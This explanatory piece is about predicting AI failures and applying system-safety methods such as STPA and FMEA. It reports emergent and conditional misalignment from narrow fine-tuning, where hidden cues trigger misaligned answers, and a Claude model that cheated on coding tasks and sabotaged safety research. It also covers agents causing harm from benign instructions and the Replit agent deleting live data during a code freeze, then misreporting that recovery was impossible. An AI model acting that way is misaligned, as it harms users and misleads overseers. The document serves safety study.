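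The choice of metric probably doesn't fully explain sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet, still show discontinuities when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth metric can measure the wrong thing. One such metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

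The same paper compared abilities against training loss instead of model size and found that some appear only once the loss falls below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that the threshold remains even when abilities are measured with continuous metrics. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the sudden appearance of abilities as contested.

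The dispute has limited importance for a developer who wants to predict failures. Users usually need the whole answer to be right, and a refund amount with two of its three digits correct is still wrong. A smoother metric gives earlier warning of an ability, but only if someone has decided to track that ability. Uneven abilities therefore make kinds of failure hard to foresee mainly for people who haven't thought of the ability involved.

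### Failures on easy tasks

People often assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, so they expect an accountant who can handle a merger to be able to add up a column of figures. This assumption is unsafe for language models, which may solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Zhou had already published on failures at easy tasks in *Nature* in 2024. At the shop, the engineer might spend her testing time on complicated returns with discount codes, see them all pass, and assume without testing that the system can handle the simple return of a kettle.

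An overall score does not help predict how a system will do on an individual problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that one cannot predict from this score whether the model will solve a particular problem, even if the problem is known to be very easy or very hard.

They tried to do better by rating what each task demands. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the task is. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and added a nineteenth number for how hard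 each answer was to guess. For each of 15 models, they then trained a simple statistical program to predict from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly.

The researchers judged the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gave a question the model answered correctly a better chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its stated probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies, with average errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. A language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned for the same job did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell much more on new benchmarks.

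At 0.75, the program still puts one such pair in four in the wrong order. On new benchmarks, its score fell most for models that reason before they answer, by 0.05 to 0.11, and such models have since become standard. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their collection of tasks and a shortage of questions too hard for the strongest models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1. The collection also contained few agent-like tasks.

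Zhou and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2026. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's web page about the method, it predicts the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 version, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The AUROC figures for the two models in that version were 0.88 and 0.87, but an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions were correct.

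When people and models find different tasks hard, it is more difficult to predict which tasks a model will fail than what kinds of errors it will make or how often. For example, models are known to make arithmetic errors, and a tester can count them, but the difficulty of a sum is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Demand ratings partly predict which tasks will fail, and a company could use them to send doubtful tasks to a person, but they can't predict how random sampling will affect a particular answer.

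### Training that changes more than it was meant to

Companies often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The shop might fine-tune its chatbot on old customer conversations and check whether it handles refunds better, but it would be less likely to check whether the chatbot had started recommending sleeping pills to bored customers.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight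 questions that the researchers had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the controls in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The misalignment disappeared when the group removed the security holes from the training code, and mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Apparently, the misalignment depended on the assistant harming a user who trusted it. Evans suggests that the training changes the assistant's whole personality, because a character who is malicious only about Python and decent about everything else would be very odd and would rarely appear in the text the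 model learned from. He adds that nobody has a full explanation.

Before publishing its results on emergent misalignment, the group showed other researchers a long list of real and invented experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. Evans reported in his announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* records that Evans cited this survey when people on Twitter later said the finding was obvious. Including invented results was a good precaution against hindsight. But Evans himself called it "a little survey", his announcement gave no figures, and the group had some interest in having found something surprising. He also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. On this evidence,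 most specialists had not foreseen the kind of failure that the original experiment revealed.

Researchers now expect that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in other areas, but they disagree about when this happens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts from other fields, respectively. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and found the effect in both runs for only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models showed it with one seed but not the other, so chance differences between training runs, which D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers, can also affect whether a language model becomes misaligned. *Persona-Model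 Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four models it tested, including two versions of Qwen with more than 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the problem to overtraining and think it is avoidable. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy that was no worse aligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task.

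Other work suggests that misalignment may not require harmful training examples. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, models trained on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. Schreiber and Goldstein would not automatically count this as emergent misalignment, because they subtract any harm that comes from fine-tuning on secure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that a low rate can conceal a large change in one behaviour.

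A follow-up by Dubiński and colleagues shows that standard tests can miss misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code after mixing in ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy other researchers had proposed. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, as if it were code. The share of misaligned answers was 25.0% for that mixture, and 22.3% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

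The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one training set, a fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. A developer who used only the standard questions would estimate a rate near zero, which would be about right except when users mentioned fish. The finding also weakens the case for early stopping, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose their safe copies with a benchmark not built around such cues. In their own adversarial tests, Qwen3-235B, one of the two large models that had consistently shown the effect, behaved much like its fully trained version even when they had stopped its training early. A developer who knows which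 training examples were bad can guess the trigger, but if a few got into a large training set by accident, she may not know they are there.

Evans concedes that the original experiment was artificial, but he described two cases closer to ordinary practice. In the first, Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which allowed it to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase. In the second, Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic doesn't release such models, but its staff use them in developing others.

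Developers may be able to predict which questions will be affected. Before any narrow training, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question. From these recordings they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers would be after the training. If the result holds up, a developer could look for vulnerable questions before fine-tuning, but only among those she had thought to include.

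### Severe harm from harmless instructions

An agent can also behave unexpectedly when its instructions are harmless and its training had no known problems. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its ordinary screens and menus. (This is not the Jones group that forecast rare behaviours.) In one example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access. While setting it up, the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

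Jones, Zhang and colleagues define an unintended behaviour as an unsafe one that departs from the user's intentions and arises "inadvertently from benign instruction and environment contexts", without any attacker. They exclude ordinary mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. The agent must have worked towards the harmful result on purpose, usually because it misread what the user wanted, and they look for evidence of this in its written reasoning. Under this definition, a chatbot that confused two figures in a refund would not qualify, although its designers would call the result an accident. They expect more capable agents to make fewer such slips, but they don't think capability alone will stop agents from misreading users' intentions.

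Such misreadings are possible because no instruction lists everything the user wants left alone. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a folder assumes it will keep the files she needs. The study repeatedly found cases where agents deleted too much after a vague request to clean up.

The researchers started from ordinary tasks in a public benchmark and searched for realistic, harmless-looking versions of them that would lead to harm. The table shows how often a search succeeded, and how often an automated evaluator rated the harm as high or critical in severity.

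| Agent | Operating-system tasks: any harm | High or critical | Tasks across several programs: any harm | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 10.1% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 13.2% | 67.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 15.0% | 86.7% | 15.3% |

These success rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the search could try several wordings. The evaluator also overcounted, as researchers confirmed only 79.5% of the flagged cases they checked by hand. For 30 especially dangerous operating-system scenarios with Claude 4.5 Opus, the automated figure of 93.3% fell to 56.7% after they checked it.

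The safety of the original tasks is also uncertain. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers ran each task five times and kept only tasks with no harm in any run. By the formula behind the rule of three, five runs without harm are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). Some of the harm may therefore have come from running a risky task more times rather than from the new wording.

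Other models also failed. The researchers ran 117 instructions, all confirmed by hand, three times each on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once. Claude 4.6 Opus, a newer model, caused harm in 80% of the worst operating-system scenarios and 70% of those involving several programs, though the researchers had done only a preliminary check of these results.

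A search like this can show a developer that agents delete too much when asked to clean up. To learn how often this will happen, she needs a sample of her own users' requests, like the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed.

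## How safety engineers look for hazards in whole systems

Some failures arise only when components work together, so nobody can find them by testing each component alone. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the descent engines. But unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers expected this from such sensors, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, so the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved normally and the software met its requirements, so each could have passed a separate test.

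Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can prevent such accidents. Engineers have also developed methods for finding hazards in a design before anything goes wrong. These methods mainly predict which kinds of failure could happen, though some also estimate how often.

### Whether accidents are normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however carefully people run them. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

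Perrow blamed the combination of *complex interactions* and *tight coupling*. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow as they happen. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, leaving little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over when a professor is ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly simple. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, faster than anyone can respond. Perrow called such accidents "normal" to mean that they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

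Both properties were present in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which staff of two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed in a joint report later that year. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These are contracts whose value follows the share prices of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy, but much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms were passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined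 holdings.

The interaction was complex because each program followed its own rules and nobody had designed the loop between them. The coupling was tight because the programs reacted within seconds, and firms that trade in both markets carried the fall from futures to shares. Some shares briefly sold for a cent. The exchange's computers then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause had loosened the coupling long enough for buyers to return. (American prosecutors later charged a trader in Britain with manipulating the market that day, so part of the crash may have been misuse.)

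Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, that did dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Their staff took small failures seriously, kept learning, and let experienced people on the spot make decisions in a crisis. According to high-reliability theory, an organisation with the right habits can avoid the accidents Perrow considered inevitable.

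Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object to both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They point out that examples cannot settle the dispute, because each plane crash seems to support Perrow and the long decline in crashes seems to support his opponents. They also argue that Perrow's classification predicts accidents poorly. He counted aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, but airlines have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing and mining as less complex or less tightly coupled, yet mines, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents.

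Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was wrong to classify whole industries, because engineers choose how tightly to couple each system they design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers coupled it loosely, dividing the airspace into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. It is therefore a poor counterexample to Perrow's theory, because it lacks tight coupling, one of the theory's two properties. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly some systems were coupled from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

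The record of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence against Perrow than it seems, because by the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental detonation are compatible with a rate as high as one every 20 years. But the objection about design is convincing, and more useful to engineers. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. If both are matters of design, an engineer can reduce them even in an industry that Perrow considered dangerous.

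They also agree with Perrow that *redundancy*, the use of backups, has limits. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal, and both seals failed. Removing the hazard is usually cheaper and more effective than adding a backup. If the shop has a second language model check the first one's refunds, both may misread "refund the amount" in the same way. A fixed limit in the payment software would apply however the models read the phrase.

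### How tightly AI systems are coupled

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even AI systems built for narrow tasks often operate in opaque, tightly coupled networks and under competitive pressure, so errors can spread before anyone detects them. Williams and Yampolskiy agree in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder to understand and normal accidents more common. They warn that tools for explaining AI decisions can add to the confusion if the explanations are wrong, much as two pressure gauges that disagreed at Three Mile Island left the operators less certain than before.

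Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how other researchers tried to reconcile Perrow with his critics. A careful organisation starts with good procedures, and for a while high-reliability theory describes it well. Over the years its staff take shortcuts to save time, and nothing bad happens. Then an emergency requires the close coordination that the original procedures assumed, but the staff are no longer capable of it, and Perrow's theory describes what follows. The same researchers note that an inevitable accident hardly matters if it is likely to happen long after the system is retired.

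Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that AI so far met only one of Perrow's two conditions. They considered AI models very complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected this to change and thought a serious accident would then be only a matter of time. They were not entirely consistent, because they also gave an example of tight coupling between a voice assistant and a credit card, in which children ordered toys through Amazon's Alexa without their parents' knowledge.

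Their reason no longer applies to the agents that AI companies use in their own work. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might use a coding agent internally. After the agent writes code, automated tests and an AI reviewer check it, and a person approves it. Another automated system monitors the agent's work. The new code becomes part of what the agent reads before its next task, so a mistake can influence later work. Information also passes directly between tools and models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that software often adds a tool's output to the text the model reads, where it can affect all the model's later reasoning.

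These systems are tightly coupled in that one part depends on another's data. The design determines whether they are also tightly coupled in time, as Leveson and colleagues would expect. Requiring a person to approve each change slows the spread of errors. In the scenario Carlucci and colleagues describe, however, the monitor reads a session only after it has ended, so its warning may arrive when the code is already in use, and the code can then spread faster than the warning.

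The number of linked models is a poor measure of coupling. The shop has only one model, but if its refunds go out immediately, the chatbot and the bank account are tightly coupled. Holding large refunds for a day would loosen the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a screen that asks the user to confirm an action before the system carries it out. This works only if the user reads the screen, and someone who approves 200 actions a day may stop reading it.

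### Looking for failures component by component

The older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, engineers list what each part is supposed to do and the ways in which it could go wrong. For each of these *failure modes* they score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detecting the problem, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and usually deal with the highest numbers first. An FMEA of the shop's chatbot might include these entries, with invented scores:

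| Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds too much | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 |
| Shows a customer someone else's order | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Never sends a refund that is due | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

The table makes the engineers consider every function and gives them somewhere to start. But the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks can mislead. A severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, and the shop might reasonably fix the privacy problem first even though it has a lower number. The method also considers failures one part at a time, so an engineer could list the failure modes of the lander's sensors and software without noticing that the normal behaviour of one was dangerous for the other.

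A *fault tree* starts from the harmful event and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with AND when all must occur and with OR when any one is enough. For the shop to pay a wrong refund, the refund request must contain a wrong amount AND the check on refunds must miss it. The amount is wrong if the database returns an old price OR the model picks the wrong figure. Suppose the database is wrong in 0.0002 of cases, the model is wrong in 0.001, and the check misses one wrong amount in 100. The shop will pay a wrong refund in about 0.0012 × 0.01 = 0.000012 of cases. At 5,000 requests a day, that is about one every 17 days.

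This calculation assumes that the check fails independently of what it is checking. If the check gets its prices from the same database, it will approve every refund based on an old price. The rate of wrong refunds then rises to about 0.0002 + 0.00001 = 0.00021, or roughly one a day. The engineer would have to notice that two branches of her tree depend on the same database, and the diagram doesn't show this unless she draws it in.

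Leveson and Thomas object more generally to such calculations because software and people do not fail at random the way metal parts do. Their objection applies less to language models, because an engineer can measure how often a model picks the wrong figure. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees because a fault tree traces harm to failures of individual parts and assumes an identifiable triggering event, but people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without any such event.

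Carmakers have had to deal with hazards that involve no malfunction. A camera can work properly and still fail to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The international standard ISO 21448 covers such cases and divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test drives. This division allows for hazards missing from the engineers' list, but it does not identify them. If a test produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often unknown hazards lead to failures, provided that a tester would recognise the failures.

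### STPA on the refund chatbot

*Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. In his slides *STPA Introduction* (2024), Thomas explains that the controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, its picture of the process's state. Accidents often happen when this picture is wrong, as when the lander's process model showed the spacecraft already on the ground.

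An earlier version of the slides, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four steps.

**1. Losses and hazards.** The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. For the shop, these might be losing money, causing a customer financial trouble and revealing private data. They then list the states of the system that could lead to these losses:

- H1: The shop pays a customer more than it owes, or pays before it owes anything.
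- H2: A customer does not receive money that the shop owes.
- H3: A customer can see another customer's order.

**2. The control structure.** Next they draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. The manager controls the chatbot by writing its instructions, and the chatbot controls the payment system by sending refund commands. The chatbot gets its feedback from the order database and the payment system, and the manager gets hers from complaints and monthly accounts.

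The drawing shows both the missing check on refunds and a problem with the feedback. Customers who receive too little will complain, but many who receive too much will not, so the manager could go weeks without hearing about the more expensive error.

**3. Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then go through each command and ask when it would be dangerous. They consider four possibilities, which Sassofia's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024) lists on slides credited to Leveson. This is how they apply to the refund command:

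| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is not given | The kettle arrives, but the chatbot never sends the refund | H2 |
| An unsafe command is given | The chatbot refunds $180 for a $30 kettle | H1 |
| A command comes too early or too late | The chatbot refunds the kettle before the customer has sent it back | H1 |
| A command stops too soon or continues too long | The payment system is slow to reply, so the chatbot keeps resending the command and pays three times | H1 |

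The engineer had considered only the second row. The interaction in the last row can happen even if nothing is broken. The payment system may be slow but correct, and the chatbot may be following an instruction to retry until it gets a reply.

**4. Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe command. The chatbot might refund $180 because of the ambiguous instruction, because the customer claimed to have paid $180 for the kettle, or because an earlier refund in the same conversation was for $180. It might pay too early because the database marks an order "return started" when the customer prints a label, and the chatbot treats this as proof that the kettle has arrived. The analysts also ask why nobody would correct the mistake, and the missing complaints are one reason.

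The results become *safety constraints*, which the system must satisfy whatever the cause. Carlucci and colleagues get their first constraints by reversing the hazards, and then add others for what should happen if the system enters a hazardous state anyway. The shop could adopt these:

- The payment system must refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid for the items returned.
- It must pay no more than one refund for each item, however often it receives the command.
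- If a wrong refund does go out, the shop must detect it within a day by comparing all payments with the orders.

The first constraint would have stopped the original $180 refund, even though none of the constraints mentions the ambiguous instruction. It would also stop a wrong refund whose cause nobody had listed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes finding constraints through STPA and enforcing them outside the model, by tracking where each piece of information came from and blocking forbidden uses. For example, the shop could require that the refund amount come from the order database and never from a customer's message. Ordinary software can enforce this rule every time, whereas an instruction to the chatbot only makes a violation less likely.

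### The deleted database

The Replit agent that deleted a production database is a useful test because the loss was real and the cause fairly simple. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and posting about it publicly. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped the application's live data, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

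The first step of STPA would have been too general to help much, since anyone would list the loss of live data as something to prevent. The second step, drawing the control structure, would have exposed the hazard. The drawing would show Lemkin's freeze as a command to the agent, which has its own connection to the live database. Because the freeze doesn't act on the database directly, it protects the data only as long as the agent obeys. In the third step, the analysts would have listed a delete command sent by the agent during a freeze as an unsafe action. In the fourth, they might have noticed that Lemkin relied on the agent to tell him whether he could recover the data, and that the agent could be wrong.

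Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures are the kind of constraint STPA produces, because they hold even if the agent ignores an instruction.

The right diagram is easy to draw after the event. An engineer who had asked what the agent was able to delete would have found the same hazard without any formal method. An FMEA would probably have included it too, under "deletes the wrong data", but might have ranked it low. Its priority would be 54, well below that of the excessive refund in the earlier table, if it had a severity of 9, a likelihood of 2 because the agent usually follows instructions, and a detection score of 3 because missing data is easy to notice. STPA does not estimate likelihood, so confidence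 in the agent would not have lowered the hazard's ranking.

### Evidence from machine learning

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. They also report that in some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of an accident that had happened without the analysts knowing about it. That is a good test, but Leveson and Thomas promote the method, and they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for the details.

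The trials on machine learning are much less demanding. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each of three areas: the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with its filters, and the artists' use of the product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

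For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both showed that a filter for removing foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Many such words come from marginalised groups, so the product might serve artists from these groups badly. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. FMEA covered the data-processing steps, while STPA also covered the people who gave each other instructions.

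The study shows that people can use these methods on machine learning without knowing much about the inside of the model. It had no comparison group of sensible people given 10 hours and no method, so it does not show that using the methods uncovers more hazards. The researchers also did not check whether the hazards led to harm in practice. They call the work a proof of concept and note that none of them had 10 years' experience in safety engineering.

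*From Silos to Systems* (2024), by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, adapted STPA for AI. It used three real cases and a trial with graduate students, and concluded that the method's concepts "apply readily". The students helped improve the guidelines, but classroom use is weak evidence of what a company would find.

Carlucci and colleagues chose a more current system, the internal coding agent. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the abilities of the model in use. One unsafe control action was giving the shutdown command only after the agent had done damage. This could happen without any component failing, for instance because the company's approval process was too slow. They also used a related method, FRAM, to look for ways ordinary variation could add up to a hazard. For example, when a company replaces its model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the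 monitoring may still be adjusted to the old model.

The analysts caution that others would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards they found occurs in a real company, and they did not rank them because they lacked the data to estimate likelihood or severity. They also discarded some of their initial findings, including one about stolen data that was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed.

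Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest loss scenarios and warn that this may have affected which ones they considered. Tools that automate more of the analysis can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted tool for hazard analysis. One hazard it found was that the tool might email a report while errors remained unresolved. The researchers turned the results into 29 principles for the tool and linked each to the code that enforces it.

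Companies may be slow to adopt these methods even if they work. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most liked the structure that FMEA and STPA would bring. But one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and several people wanted evidence of results before trying STPA. The interviewees also doubted that either method would work for a model without a defined use, such as a large language model.

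### Safety without a specification

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that AI safety research has largely ignored the engineering tradition of looking for hazards in whole systems. The brief follows Raji and Dobbe's earlier criticism of the field and responds to the first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), which defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that outputs are neither safe nor dangerous in themselves, because the harm depends on who receives them, what they are connected to and what people do next.

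According to the brief, researchers confuse safety with reliability. A reliable component is not enough to make a system safe. Dobbe's example is an accurate face-recognition system used by people who want to persecute a minority, but that is a case of misuse, so the lander is a better example. A system can also be safe when some of its components are unreliable. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots receive updates and know how to deal with unexpected weather.

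Dobbe also objects to describing harm from malfunctions as "unintended" without saying whose intentions are meant. Users may be unable to foresee a malfunction, but developers who know that a system malfunctions in a certain way can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it. Krueger has a similar complaint about the word "accident", though Dobbe is concerned with products already in use.

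The charge of neglect is somewhat overstated. Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 report recommended system-safety methods, although its summary left them out. But much of the research on language models measures only the model. For example, a test of how often the model writes "180" cannot show that the payment system will accept it.

A more serious difficulty is that classic software safety methods need a specification, a statement of what the program should do in each situation. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that engineers normally check a program against its specification, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. Nobody has written down what it should do with every input, so it is unclear what to check it against. FMEA has the same problem, because a failure mode is a way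 that something can fail to do what it is supposed to do. One interviewee in the 2022 study said it would be very hard to divide a large model into separate functions.

Software has no physical limits, so developers can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do, or even what it should not do. Leveson calls this the *curse of flexibility*. Dobbe considers generative AI the most extreme case, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that simpler systems may be the better choice when lives are at stake.

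STPA partly avoids the difficulty because its constraints apply to the whole system. Engineers can set a limit on refunds without describing how the model should answer every customer. Kroll and Berzins describe a similar approach, in which engineers set bounds and show that any behaviour within them is safe. They warn that such a claim depends on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true. The shop's limit, for example, works only if the prices in the database are right.

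The approach also needs constraints that software can check. "No refund above the price paid" is easy to check, but "no dangerous medical advice" requires a judgement about each answer, and a language model that makes this judgement may be wrong too. An agent told to clean up a folder also has to judge which files the user wants to keep, but the engineer can choose a constraint that doesn't depend on that judgement, such as keeping every deleted file for 30 days.

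## Warnings before an accident and judgement after it

Finding a hazard helps prevent an accident only if somebody acts on it. After an accident, investigators often learn that someone inside the organisation had described the problem beforehand, sometimes in writing. The people in charge may have ignored a clear warning. But investigators already know the outcome, and they may have picked the one warning that came true out of hundreds that did not.

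### How organisations come to ignore warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, read 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters typically had a long *incubation period*, when events that contradicted people's beliefs about the danger accumulated and nobody noticed them or put them together. In one of his main cases, a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Heaps in the area had slid before, and a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board three years earlier about the danger to the school.

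Turner gave several reasons why such information has so little effect. Different people hold different pieces of it. Organisations tend to assume that outsiders who complain know less than their own experts. Staff who are dealing with one visible problem may mistake it for the whole problem.

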